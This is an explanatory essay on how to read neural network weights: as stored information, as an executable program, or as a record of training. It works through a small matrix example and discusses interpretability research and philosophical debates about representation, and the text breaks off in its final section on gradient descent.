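# What a neural network's weights encode: stored information, executable procedures and records of training

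## Weights, activations and three ways to read a weight

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts them step by step until the function gives useful outputs, and afterwards they stay fixed. A language model that a company publishes for download is mostly a file of these numbers, often many billions, plus comparatively short code that specifies the order of the arithmetic.

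Researchers read the numbers in such a file in three ways. They can treat the weights as a store of information, as a program that specifies operations for the rest of the system to carry out, or as a record of the accumulated effect of all the updates made during training. These readings are compatible, but they require different evidence, and demonstrating one need not establish the others. For example, someone who claims that a model contains a certain poem may mean that the text can be recovered from the weights, that the weights make the network produce it when a user types the first line, or that the poem was in the training data and affected the weights in some way.

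### What happens when a network runs

In the usual notation, a network computes y = f(x; θ), where x is the input, y is the output, θ is all the weights, and f is the architecture, the fixed plan for which numbers to multiply and add, and in what order. One evaluation of this function is called a forward pass, and θ does not change during the pass.

Activations are the numbers that change from input to input. In the basic scheme described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Connectionism*, each unit multiplies the activation of every unit that feeds into it by the weight of the connection, adds up the results, and usually modifies the sum, for example by setting it to zero unless it reaches a threshold. The result is the unit's own activation, which a positive weight raises and a negative weight lowers. Activations last only until the run ends, so a chatbot that refers to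 a remark from ten minutes ago has normally received that remark again as part of its input. Its weights are the same as before the conversation began.

Units are arranged in layers, and the weights between two layers form a matrix W, so a layer's main step is the multiplication y = Wx. Most current language models use an architecture called the transformer, which cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of activations, for each token. A transformer layer typically has two parts. One is the MLP (multilayer perceptron) or feed-forward block, which works on each token's vector separately. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) writes this block as W₂ relu(W₁x), leaving out its constant offsets. The block multiplies x by one matrix, applies the function relu, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplies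 the result by a second matrix. The other part is a set of attention heads, which carry information between tokens. A head uses weight matrices to compute a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. The better one token's query matches another token's key, the more of that other token's value the head adds in. The literature calls these matching scores "attention weights", but they are activations, because the network computes them afresh for every input.

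### One matrix, three readings

A matrix of four numbers is enough to show how the readings differ. Suppose a layer should return the value v₁ = (2, 1) for the key k₁ = (1, 0), and the value v₂ = (0, 3) for the key k₂ = (0, 1). There is a standard recipe for this. The outer product vkᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of v times the j-th number of k. One takes the outer product of each pair and adds them:

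W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ

The product v₁k₁ᵀ has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 0), and v₂k₂ᵀ has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 3), so their sum W has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). Then Wk₁ = v₁(k₁ᵀk₁) + v₂(k₂ᵀk₁). The keys have length 1 and are perpendicular, so k₁ᵀk₁ = 1 and k₂ᵀk₁ = 0, which gives Wk₁ = v₁. Similarly, Wk₂ = v₂.

On the store reading, W is a table with two entries. Engineers call a matrix used this way an associative memory. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020) points out that any matrix can serve as one, and that retrieval is free of error if the keys are at right angles to each other and have unit length. The paper examines an image generator for outdoor scenes of churches. It takes a layer usually described as a set of filters and treats it as a memory, in which a key of 512 numbers retrieves a pattern of 2,304 numbers that draws a small arrangement of shapes. For transformers, *Birth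 of a Transformer* (2023) similarly describes weight matrices as weighted sums of outer products, and *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) extends the treatment to attention and MLP weights together. Some of the evidence comes from very small models. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey, describes a two-layer transformer with a single attention head, trained on artificial word-pair data, in which the matrix at the output of the attention block served as the memory.

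A sum of outer products can also be held in activations rather than weights. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) shows that an attention layer builds such a sum from the keys and values of the text it is processing. This sum serves as a short-term memory, while the feed-forward block is a long-term memory stored in weights. Finding that a network retrieves a value by its key therefore doesn't show whether the pair was in the weights or the activations.

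On the program reading, W is a rule: the first output is twice the first input, and the second output is the first input plus three times the second. The rule takes any input. It turns (1, 1) into (2, 4) and (−5, 0.5) into (−10, −3.5). Someone with only the rule would have no particular reason to ask which pairs somebody had put in.

Reading W as a record of training requires a training history. Suppose W starts as all zeros and is trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error. If the loss is half the squared error and the step size is 1, each step adds the outer product of the current error (the target minus the actual output) and the input. The network first sees k₁ with the target v₁. Its output is zero, so the error is v₁ and the step adds v₁k₁ᵀ. It then sees k₂ with the target v₂ and again outputs zero, so the step adds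 v₂k₂ᵀ, and W is the sum of the two updates.

Irie and colleagues state this for any linear layer inside a deep network that learns by gradient descent. After T training inputs x₁, …, x_T the matrix is

W = W₀ + e₁x₁ᵀ + e₂x₂ᵀ + … + e_Tx_Tᵀ

where W₀ is the starting matrix and e_t the error signal that reached the layer at step t, namely minus the learning rate times the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. It follows that one could throw the updated matrix away, keep W₀ and the list of pairs, and compute the same outputs by comparing each new input with every old one. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026) takes this as its starting point and describes the layer as a database that grows by one pair with every training example.

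### The same matrix from other pairs

A different pair of keys and values gives the same W. The keys a = (1, 1)/√2 and b = (1, −1)/√2 also have length 1 and are at right angles. Their values are (2, 4)/√2 and (2, −2)/√2. The outer product for a has rows (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the one for b has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). They sum to W, with rows (2, 0) and (1, 3).

So a layer that learned the pairs for k₁ and k₂ and a layer that learned the pairs for a and b can end with identical weights. They then give the same output for every input, and no test of the finished matrix can reveal which pairs it learned. If we rotate the two keys together by any angle and match each with the output W gives for it, we get another list that reproduces W exactly. The weights therefore determine the layer's behaviour but not a unique list of stored items.

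Whether the layer's output is generalisation or recall depends on the training data, which are not in W. For example, the output for (1, 1) is (2, 4). If training used k₁ and k₂, the layer has combined two things it learned to produce an output for a new input. If training used a and b, (1, 1) is a longer version of a, and the output is the learned value scaled to match.

Irie and colleagues note that the decomposition is not unique. They prefer the one made of training examples because it ties a present output to particular past inputs. That is a good reason, but writing down the list of examples requires a log of the training run, as the sizes show. Two pairs of two-dimensional vectors take eight numbers, while W has only four. In general, the list needs (d_in + d_out) × T numbers besides the starting matrix, for inputs of d_in numbers and outputs of d_out. Their remark that "nothing is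 forgotten" applies to the system that keeps the whole list. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) makes the stronger claim that linear layers themselves retain information about all training inputs, even if access to it may be lost. This overstates what the matrix retains. If one update adds an outer product and a later one subtracts it, the list grows by two entries, but the two updates cancel in W, which holds only the starting matrix plus the sum of the updates.

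Two-by-two matrices also somewhat overstate the freedom to choose keys and values. In a real network, a layer's keys are the activations that earlier layers produce, and many conceivable keys never occur. In an MLP, the relu acts on each hidden unit separately, so rotating the hidden units generally changes the function. The rows of W₁ and the columns of W₂ therefore form a less arbitrary list of keys and values than most, although they need not match anything that appeared in training.

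### Data or instructions?

Is the 3 in the corner of W data or part of an instruction? Computer designers faced a general form of this question in the 1940s. *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept* (Haigh, Priestley and Rope, 2014) revisits the 1945 report on the EDVAC, a planned electronic computer. The report, which circulated under John von Neumann's name, argued for keeping code and numbers in one memory. The reasons were largely practical. Von Neumann expected his problems to need much more memory for data than for code, and a single mechanism for both would simplify the machine. J. Presper Eckert had helped design the earlier ENIAC, which was set up with cords, plugs and switches. He wanted shorter set-up times, and he liked that a common memory let the user decide how to divide it between program and data. In 1947 his collaborator John Mauchly pointed out that because instructions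 are stored in the same way as numbers, one set of instructions can modify another.

Haigh and colleagues warn against relying on the phrase "stored program", which they trace to an IBM team in 1949. Any program a machine can run must be stored in some form. The narrower, more useful point is that nothing about the digits in a shared memory marks them as code or data. They act as an instruction when the control circuits fetch them and as a number when the arithmetic circuits do.

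A neural network has no such pair of routes, since the architecture uses nearly every weight in the same way, by multiplying an activation by it. But what a weight does still depends on the computation that uses it, so a file of weights without its architecture determines neither a table nor a rule. For example, *Key-value memory in the brain* writes the input on the left of the matrix, as xW, while Irie and colleagues write Wx. With the input on the left, the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (1, 3) returns (2, 0) for the key (1, 0) and (1, 3) for the key (0, 1), so the same four numbers make a different table than they do under Wx. Under Wx, adding a relu after the multiplication changes the output for the input (1, −1) from (2, −2) to (2, 0).

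The comparison with EDVAC is also limited because EDVAC could rewrite its instructions as it ran, whereas an ordinary forward pass does not change the weights. ENIAC is a closer match after its 1948 conversion, when it held its instructions and constant data in read-only memory.

An older distinction in artificial intelligence and philosophy is between declarative knowledge, which is knowing that something is so (a dog is an animal), and procedural knowledge, which is knowing how to do something (square a number). Winograd (1974), in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, treated formal logic and computer programs as opposite extremes of this distinction and compared their trade-offs. A fact in logic holds regardless of what else is in the system, so one can add facts freely, but the systems of the time had to search for the relevant facts and could handle fewer than a hundred, often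 fewer than ten. A program doesn't have to work out what to do next, because its author decided in advance, but changing one subroutine can disrupt everything that uses it.

Most real systems mix the two. Winograd's example is a program for astronomical orbits, which has some of its astronomy in the procedure and some in constants and arrays. A single piece of knowledge can also be expressed either way. "If X is on Z and Z is on Y, then X is on Y" is a formula of logic; in the programming language Planner, it becomes a procedure that tries to establish that X is on Y by establishing that X is on some Z and that this Z is on Y. Winograd also reports an extreme view, Carl Hewitt's, that even the number 3 is a procedure that receives messages such as "+" and replies to them. Winograd found this view uniform and often unnatural. The 3 in W can naturally be described as either a constant or the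 procedure "triple the second input and add it to the second output".

Modularity, Winograd's term for how far one piece of knowledge can change without disturbing the rest, is more useful than the labels, because one can test it. Change v₂ from (0, 3) to (0, 5) by adding 2 to the corner of W. The key k₁ still returns (2, 1), and the operation looks exactly like correcting one line of a table. But the keys a and b now return (2, 6)/√2 and (2, −4)/√2, and somebody who had those two in mind would say that the general procedure had changed. An edit is local relative to a set of inputs, and a report of a successful edit has to be read together with the inputs that the experimenters tried. (Whether a locally editable weight also represents something is a further question, for which philosophers have proposed tests of their own.)

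### Weights as a compiled program

The program reading has its best-known statement in a comparison with software. Voss and colleagues, in *Visualizing Weights* (2021), likened the study of a network to reverse engineering a compiled program, the machine-level form of a program from which the programmer's names and comments are gone, with the weights in the place of assembly instructions. In June 2022 one of the authors of that article, Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, set the correspondences out in a table:

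| Ordinary computer program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Program binary | Network parameters |
| Virtual machine, processor or interpreter | Network architecture |
| Program state or memory | Layer representation, activations |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction |

A virtual machine is software that executes programs written for it. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what computation a network performs by studying its internals. Olah's argument for the comparison starts from the number of possible inputs to a network, which grows exponentially with input length, so nobody can understand the network's function by going through them one by one. The same is true of ordinary software, yet engineers can understand programs they did not write, because the code is a finite description of what the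 program does on every input, just as the weights are for a network.

A finite description helps only if one can read it, which requires knowing what its variables stand for. The statement y = x + 5 means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y are. Similarly, a weight describes how one activation affects a later one, and Olah concludes that one must understand both activations to understand the weight. *Visualizing Weights* gives an example from InceptionV1, an image classifier. The weights into one of its units are an uninformative block of numbers until one knows which visual features the units feeding into it respond to. With that knowledge, one can see that the unit detects cars by responding to windows above wheels.

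The same article shows how this can go wrong. It estimates how units influence each other across several layers by multiplying the intervening matrices together and ignoring the nonlinear steps. In the table's terms, this reads the binary but leaves out part of the machine. One unit in the network detects boundaries between fine and coarse texture. Certain units two layers back excite it in some contexts and inhibit it in others, but the two effects cancelled in the product, so the result suggested that those units had almost no effect on it.

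Compiled programs contain constants, text and lookup tables as well as instructions, so Olah's comparison of weights to a program binary leaves open how much of the weights is procedure and how much is stored information. Olah also notes that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so they don't correspond neatly to a program's variables. Researchers can only find out by experiment whether actual algorithms can be recovered from weights.

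### Terms for looking inside

A weight is hard to interpret without the activations on either side of it, so most methods work through activations. A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict some property from activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If the probe succeeds, the information is available in the activations, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers use interventions, in which they change an activation or a weight and observe the effect on the output. An ablation is an intervention that removes all or part of a component. For instance, setting the 1 in W to zero makes k₁ return (2, 0) instead of (2, 1) and doesn't change the output for k₂.

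A circuit is a part of a network that researchers claim carries out a particular computation. The car detector, the window and wheel units, and the weights that connect them form a small circuit.

Superposition means that a network stores more features or items than it has separate dimensions, so that they share weights. W has room for only two keys at right angles. If a third pair is added, with key (1, 1)/√2 and value v₃, the key k₁ returns v₁ plus about 0.71 times v₃, because the new key overlaps with it. High-dimensional spaces contain a great many directions that are nearly at right angles to one another, which keeps this interference small, and *Birth of a Transformer* relies on this when it treats weight matrices as memories. But because a single weight helps store many items, an ablation meant for one of them disturbs the others.

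## When a stored weight counts as a representation

The matrix W returns the value v₁ for the key k₁, so in a plain sense it holds information about that pair. Many philosophers call something a representation only if it stands for something else and can be wrong about it, as a street map is wrong if it leaves out a bridge. The layers of mud in a river bed carry information about past floods, but nobody would say that the river uses them as a map or that they are wrong about the floods. The dispute is over whether weights are more like the map or the mud.

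### The job of a representation

In the mid-1980s William Ramsey was a graduate student at the University of California, San Diego, a centre of connectionism, the attempt to explain thought with neural networks. He kept asking how the units and connections in these models were supposed to function as representations. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), Ramsey recalls that people often shrugged and asked what else the units and connections could be doing.

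Ramsey replies with what he calls the "job description challenge". Anyone who calls a state a representation must explain how it serves as one in the process that contains it. A theory of why a state means "dog" rather than "cat" doesn't meet the challenge, because it takes for granted that the state means something. He thinks many so-called representations only respond reliably to a stimulus and set off other states, so "relay" describes them better. He accepts two kinds as genuine. One is the input or output of a sub-computation. For example, if part of a system adds, its inputs have to stand for numbers. The other is an element of an internal model that the system uses in place of the thing modelled.

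Ramsey argues that weights don't meet this standard. In the chapter *Tacit representation and its problems*, he examines the idea that a system represents some of its knowledge "tacitly", through its dispositions (its tendencies to act in certain ways under certain conditions). The idea became important with connectionism, whose supporters usually say that a network's knowledge is in its weights. Ramsey rejects it because he thinks that saying the weights represent something adds nothing to the explanation. Fixed weights give a network tendencies to produce certain outputs for certain inputs, much as the structure of sugar gives it a tendency to dissolve. In a review of the book, Sprevak notes that on this argument cognitive scientists could replace most of their talk of representation with talk of relays and dispositions and carry on much as before.

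Ramsey believes that connectionists talk about representations because they kept the term from the older theory of the mind as a symbol-processing computer, where it had a real explanatory role. *Representation Reconsidered* opens with a comparison from astronomy. When astronomers believed that the stars turned around the Earth every night, they needed a solid sphere to hold the stars in position. Copernicus proposed that the Earth turned instead, which made the sphere unnecessary, but he kept it anyway.

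Ramsey gave a more specific reason for doubting that weights are representations in a 1997 article, which O'Brien and Opie (2005) quote at length in *How do connectionist networks compute?* A conventional program stores the commands for different steps in distinct structures. In a trained network, Ramsey wrote, all the know-how is superimposed on all the weights, and nobody can say that a particular weight encodes a particular command. This claim is partly empirical, and it doesn't hold for every network. In InceptionV1's car detector, researchers can identify which weights help detect windows and which help detect wheels. Ramsey could still call the detector a relay, but he couldn't argue that its weights have no identifiable functions.

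### Following a rule and conforming to one

*Does the Eye Know Calculus?* (de Sousa, 1991) describes a scale from merely conforming to a rule to consulting one. At one end, a falling stone conforms perfectly to the law of falling bodies but has no knowledge of it. At the other, a cook consults a memorised recipe. The title refers to David Marr's theory of vision, in which the visual system finds edges by taking the second derivative of brightness across the image. A programmer who models this on a computer has to supply the formula, but it doesn't follow that the eye has it.

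To stay upright, a cyclist has to steer so that the curvature of the path is proportional to the angle of imbalance divided by the square of the speed. Almost no cyclist could state this rule, and stating it would not help them ride. Philosophers speak of tacit knowledge when a rule describes a skill well but the person seems to have no statement of the rule to consult.

De Sousa uses Robert Cummins's analysis of the difference between executing a program and containing a representation of it. A system executes a program if its structure makes events follow the steps that the program describes. The system doesn't need to contain a description of those steps, so a cook can execute a recipe that isn't recorded anywhere, even in the cook's mind. Some rules have to work without being written down. In Lewis Carroll's fable, Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept q because he has accepted p and "if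 p then q". The Tortoise asks him to add that step as a further premise, then asks the same about the new premise, and never arrives at q. Any reasoning system must therefore perform some operations without consulting a stated rule. In a neural network, the multiplications and additions of the architecture are operations of this kind.

It is less obvious whether weights count as representations. On an ordinary computer, they are numbers in memory, and the program that runs the network looks them up. But at that level a stored 3 represents only a multiplier, and the disputed claim is that weights represent something in the network's subject matter, such as dogs or grammar. An engineer could also build the same network from electrical resistors, and it would behave identically without looking up any numbers. So the fact that a program looks up the weights can't settle what they represent.

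A better test is whether changing some part of the weights changes the behaviour in the way the rule would lead one to expect. If it does, the rule is at least more than an observer's summary. The test comes from an example of Douglas Hofstadter's that de Sousa repeats. A computer's operating system starts to "thrash", spending its time shuffling data instead of working, when about 35 people use it at once. The programmer can't find the 35 and change it to 60, because the number describes how the whole system behaves and no line of code contains it. A network's error rate is usually like this. The 3 in W passes the test, because changing it to 5 changes the rule from "three times the second input" to "five times". But a cog in a clock also passes, so passing is not enough to meet Ramsey's demand.

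### Two networks and seventeen propositions

Before his book, Ramsey had used networks in a more radical argument. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argue that if a certain kind of network is the right model of human memory, then beliefs, as people ordinarily think of them, don't exist. They take no position on whether such networks are the right model.

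Ramsey and colleagues start their argument from three common-sense assumptions about beliefs, which together they call propositional modularity. Beliefs have meanings, they are separate from one another, and a belief can cause something on one occasion and stay idle on another. Because beliefs are separate, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. The third assumption is illustrated by Inspector Clouseau, who knows that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train is out of service. When the butler claims to have stayed at the hotel and returned on the train, Clouseau may infer that he is lying from either belief or from both, and common sense assumes that there is a fact about which it was.

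They then built a network that seems to violate it. Network A has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, which makes 68 weights and five constant offsets if every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. Its inputs are sentences coded as 16 zeros and ones, eight for the animal and eight for the property, so "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. They trained it on ten true sentences and six false ones, such as "Fish have legs", until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It also answered correctly for two sentences it had not seen, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales".

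Network A stores information about all 16 sentences, but many weights contribute to each answer, and each weight contributes to many answers. No part of the network stands for "Dogs have fur" alone. "Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology" concludes that it makes no sense to ask whether that stored item helped to cause a given answer.

They trained Network B in the same way on the same sentences plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". In a memory made of separate entries, the added sentence would have its own entry. Here the weights differ in many places, and none of the differences corresponds to the added sentence. Indefinitely many other networks could store "Dogs have fur". In the researchers' view, these networks share no feature describable in connectionist terms that would make them one kind of thing. They conclude that if memory works like this, nothing in it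 can be identified with a belief, and we should stop positing beliefs, as chemists stopped positing caloric, the fluid they once thought was heat.

The sentence "Dogs have fur" produces a pattern of four hidden activations, (21, 75, 73, 12), that is unique to that sentence. The paper argues that this pattern is not the belief itself, because a person believes for years that kangaroos are marsupials, while an activation pattern exists only during the run that produces it. A disposition to produce the pattern does last, since it depends on the weights, but the paper finds no way to separate the disposition for one sentence from the disposition for another, or to say that one was active while the other was idle. It concedes that somebody might discover a hidden, separable code in such networks, which would seriously undermine its argument.

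The widespread differences between A and B are weak evidence of how the network stored the seventeenth sentence, because networks trained on the same task can end up with very different weights. O'Brien and Opie trained 20 networks to classify colours, each from different random starting weights. They compared the weight matrices in all 190 pairs and found correlations scattered around zero. So unless A and B began from the same weights, they would have differed in many places even if both had learned the same 16 sentences. Networks with dissimilar weights can still share a feature. Renumbering a network's hidden units rearranges its weight matrices without changing its function. O'Brien and Opie's networks also shared a feature in their activations, which sorted the colours into regions that a flat plane could separate.

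Ramsey and colleagues' argument from the model to the non-existence of beliefs also assumes, as they acknowledge, that the network competes with psychological theories rather than merely describing how the brain implements one. If the network implemented a system of beliefs, it would give no reason to deny that beliefs exist. In a related objection, *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* argues that we cannot conclude that there are no tables or chairs just because quantum physics fails to vindicate the everyday view of medium-sized objects.

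### Separate items in shared weights

Ramsey and colleagues' 1990 argument treats superposition together with distribution, the spreading of one item over many places, but an item can be distributed without being superposed. They mention that a word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory. A user can still delete that sentence and no other, so if anything prevents explanations by particular stored items, it has to be superposition rather than distribution alone.

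The matrix W shows that stored items can be active separately even when they are superposed. W is the sum of the outer products for the keys a and b, so each of its four weights mixes both items. Subtracting the product for b leaves the rows (1, 1) and (2, 2). The key a still returns (2, 4)/√2, so the item for b played no part in that response. But the input (1, 0) now returns (1, 2) instead of (2, 1), so b did play a part there. The item for b is therefore idle on one occasion and active on another, although no weight belongs to it alone. Networks were supposed to be unable to do this, unlike Clouseau's two beliefs.

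The example depends on keys at right angles and a layer with no nonlinear step, and Network A has neither. The codes for "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" each contain eight ones and share six of them, so a change that removed the first sentence would probably disturb the second. This overlap probably also helps explain why the network got "Cats have legs" right without training on it. A second difficulty is that W gives no reason to prefer the pairs for a and b over those for k₁ and k₂. An explanation that cites the stored item b therefore needs support from outside the weights, either from the training record or from knowledge of which keys occur.

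So it makes sense to ask whether a particular stored item caused a response, but the question has a clear answer only to the extent that the item's contribution can be separated from the rest. The common-sense view of belief may require no more than that, since Ramsey and colleagues allow that a belief about car keys presupposes many others about cars and refrigerators. Experiments, including attempts to edit single facts, are needed to find out how separable the contributions are in a large language model.

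### Weights that resemble their subject

O'Brien and Opie accept Ramsey's demand and try to meet it. They define computation as a causal process whose course depends on what its representations are about. Connectionists usually locate the representations in the hidden activations, but the weights produce those activations. If only the activations had content, that content would have no influence on how the network arrived at them. A network that computes in O'Brien and Opie's sense must therefore have content in its weights.

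O'Brien and Opie propose that the content comes from resemblance. On their view, a column of mercury represents temperature because differences in its length match differences in temperature, even if the column shares no other property with the weather. They looked for this kind of match in networks that classify colours. Each input is a spectrum of 61 numbers, giving the share of light a surface reflects at every fifth nanometre from 400 to 700. They trained networks with three hidden units on about 25 spectra each of red, green and blue surfaces, then plotted the 61 weights leading into each hidden unit. In a typical network, each of the three curves had the shape of a different colour's average spectrum.

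Among spectra of equal length (as vectors), a hidden unit's weighted sum is greatest for the one with the same shape as its weights, so the unit measures how closely the two match. O'Brien and Opie conclude that the resemblance itself drives the processing, and that this meets Ramsey's demand for a reason to call the weights representations.

The resemblance is weaker evidence than the argument suggests, because training would tend to produce it anyway. Irie and colleagues' formula for linear layers gives the weights into a first-layer unit as their starting values plus a weighted sum of the training inputs, and a sum of spectra can easily look like a spectrum. The curves record the training inputs, but whether they also represent those inputs depends on the argument about use.

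That argument has some force, because the shape of the weights explains why the network succeeds. But the pins in a lock also match the ridges of a key, and that match causes the door to open, yet few people would say the lock represents the key. Ramsey could describe the hidden unit as a relay with a well-fitted trigger. According to Morgan's *Representations gone mental* (2013), defenders of structural representations base their case on internal models of distant things. A person can plan a route with a map without being in the city, but the red-shaped weights do nothing until a spectrum arrives. If later processing could use the weights to work out something about red surfaces when none was present, they would be much closer to what Ramsey accepts as a representation.

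The result also has limits. A unit that has to tell red from green may do better if its weights follow the difference between the two average spectra, a curve that resembles neither spectrum. If resembling the contrast between them also counts, a likeness is easy to find. In deeper layers the inputs are activations instead of wavelengths, so any likeness to the world is indirect. Even in the colour network, the red-shaped weights resemble an average of about 25 spectra, and no part of them corresponds to any single spectrum. The proposal therefore answers Ramsey's doubts about whether weights represent anything better than it answers the 1990 argument about separate beliefs.

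### Describing and directing

A weather report is supposed to match the weather, while a thermostat setting is supposed to make the room match it. De Sousa calls this a difference in direction of fit. The philosopher Ruth Millikan similarly distinguishes descriptive content, which represents how things are, from directive content, which specifies what to bring about. She argues that simple representations often have both at once, and calls those that do pushmi-pullyu representations. For example, a honeybee's dance shows other bees where the nectar is and also sends them there, without their first forming a belief about the nectar and then deciding what to do.

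Many weights can be read as either descriptions or instructions. W can be read as a record that v₁ goes with k₁, or as an instruction to output v₁ on receiving k₁. Suppose that some weights in a language model make "Paris" more likely after "The capital of France is". They could represent a fact about France or an instruction to write a word. If the model uses them only to complete that sentence, the two readings predict the same behaviour, and Millikan's category of representations that both describe and direct fits better than either reading alone.

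The readings can be told apart when the same weights have several uses. If the weights also help the model to reject the sentence "The French parliament sits in its capital, Lyon" and to plan a rail trip to the capital, it becomes useful to say that they describe something, since one fact explains several kinds of behaviour. Ward (2026) argues for a corresponding requirement on directive content: a directive state is a representation only if it can help to bring about an outcome through different sorts of behaviour, so that one can separate the state from any particular act. Weights that only raise the probability of one word after one phrase fail this test, and calling them an instruction adds nothing to saying that they trigger an output.

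Nicholas Shea's 2018 book connects content with function and use more generally. An internal state must have a usable relation to something, either a correlation, as between smoke and fire, or a structural correspondence, as between a map and a city. The state's content is what helps explain why the system succeeds when the state is correct and fails when it is not. Shea's example is a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder under many conditions. A description of its muscles and nerves would be different each time, but one explanation covers all the cases if the squirrel represents both where the feeder is and that it wants to get there.

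A trained network's weights most naturally get their function from training, which kept the weights that led to lower error. The weights that produce "Paris" then have descriptive content if the error is low because they agree with some fact, and directive content if it is low because they bring about a certain result by whatever means are available. But it is unclear which fact the descriptive content would be about. Training on text rewards predicting what people write, so the relevant fact may be that texts call Paris the capital, and only indirectly that it is the capital. These facts would differ if many texts made the same mistake.

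Yetman (2025) argues in *Representation in large language models* that Shea ties representation too closely to success. Someone who reads a correct map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, but the map still represents the city. Yetman requires only that a representation make robust behaviour possible, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in conditions.

### Information, use and error in deep networks

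Philosophers have begun to apply such criteria to current networks. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, distinguishes two senses of "representation". In the functional sense, a representation is an internal state that has some effect on behaviour, and deep networks obviously have those. In the relational sense, a model represents something when parts of the model correspond to parts of that thing. A simple statistical regression does this well, because each coefficient gives the strength of the association between one measured quantity and the result. Other models do it poorly. A lattice gas, for example, simulates a flowing liquid with points on a grid, and it reproduces the overall flow even though the grid corresponds to nothing in the liquid.

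Duede considers deep networks similar to the lattice gas. Their inputs and outputs correspond to things in the world, but he finds no general justification for assuming that their units and weights do. He gives the example of a network that predicts the energy needed to form a material. Its developers saw that its early layers grouped the chemical elements by their place in the periodic table and concluded that it had learned chemistry. Duede objects that they assumed, without establishing it, that the layers contain concepts which later layers combine. He also argues that a single weight can't have a stable meaning if every weight contributes to every content the network represents and every retraining changes all the weights.

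This is a good argument against reading weights one at a time. It is weaker against reading groups of weights, since W showed that items can share every weight and still make separate contributions. Duede's conclusion is also about what one may assume in general. He asks for a justification that doesn't presuppose the answer, and intervening on a particular circuit can sometimes provide one.

Yetman is more optimistic and argues that representations drive some of the behaviour of language models. He holds that a system represents a feature if four conditions are met: an internal state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so makes robust behaviour towards the feature possible, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. He counts memorisation and probabilistic table look-up as non-representational. On his view,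 a network could store a great deal of text in its weights without representations driving its behaviour.

The condition about information fits activations and has to change before it can apply to weights. Yetman measures information as mutual information,

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where the entropy H(X) measures how widely the probability is spread over the possible values of X, and H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains once Y is known. An activation varies from input to input, so one can ask how far it reduces uncertainty about, say, whether the sentence is in the past tense. A weight in a finished network has the same value for every input. Its entropy is zero, and so is its mutual information with anything in those inputs. Read literally, the condition implies that no weight carries information about anything.

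To fix this, we have to treat the weights as variable and consider the different networks that training might have produced. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the trainers of Network B label "Fish have eggs" true or false. If training succeeds, the weights carry one bit of information about the toss, because anyone can run the network on that sentence and find out how the coin landed. The weights carry this information only relative to a range of possible training histories, so this part of the store reading depends on the record reading.

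The conditions about use extend to weights more easily. Researchers can change a weight and check whether behaviour towards the feature changes in a way that suits its supposed content. A change to an activation affects one run, however, while a change to a weight affects every run that depends on it, so they also have to check what happens to unrelated inputs. The causal condition by itself excludes very little, since nearly every weight affects some output. (Whether a causal match is enough to show that a network implements a certain algorithm has formal tests of its own.)

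Jacqueline Harding's 2023 account, which Yetman cites on how to measure the information in activations, sets three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property of the input. The pattern must carry information about the property, the rest of the model must use that information in its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. Probes provide evidence about the first condition and interventions about the second. As an example of the third, a pattern might indicate a plural subject when the subject is singular, and its false content would explain why later layers produce a plural verb.

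When an activation represents whether a sentence's subject is plural, the input determines whether it is correct, but weights have no such standard. If the trainers of Network A had labelled "Fish have fleas" true, its weights would match the training data but not the facts about fish. If they had labelled the sentence correctly but overlapping items had made the output wrong, the error could lie in retrieval rather than in what the weights store. Whether the weights misrepresent something depends on whether they were supposed to match the facts or the data, and that depends on the purpose of the training.

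## How training writes the weights and what trace it leaves

Whatever purpose a network's training has, it reaches the weights only as a long series of small changes. In plain gradient descent, each step takes a batch of examples and computes the gradient g of the loss, which lists how steeply the loss would rise if each weight increased. The step then moves every weight the opposite way, in proportion to a learning rate η:

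θ_t = θ_{t−1} − η_t g_t

Substituting each step into the next gives the weights after T steps:

θ_T = θ_0 − (η_1g_1 + η_2g_2 + … + η_Tg_T)

The trained weights are the starting weights minus the sum of all the scaled gradients. Irie and colleagues' formula expresses this for one linear layer in terms of inputs and errors.

Each term of this sum depends on every earlier step, because g_t is the gradient at the weights θ_{t−1}. For example, suppose a network has a single weight w, which is also its output. The weight starts at 0, the loss for a target y is ½(w − y)², and the learning rate is ½, so each step moves w halfway to the target. If the targets are 4 and then 8, w goes from 0 to 2 to 5. If they are 8 and then 4, it goes from 0 to 4 and stays there. The example with target 4 moves the weight by 2 in the first run and by 0 in the second. Order made no difference for the matrix W only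 because the keys were at right angles, so neither update changed the error on the other pair. As with W, different training data can produce the same result. The targets 6 and then 7 also lead to 5.

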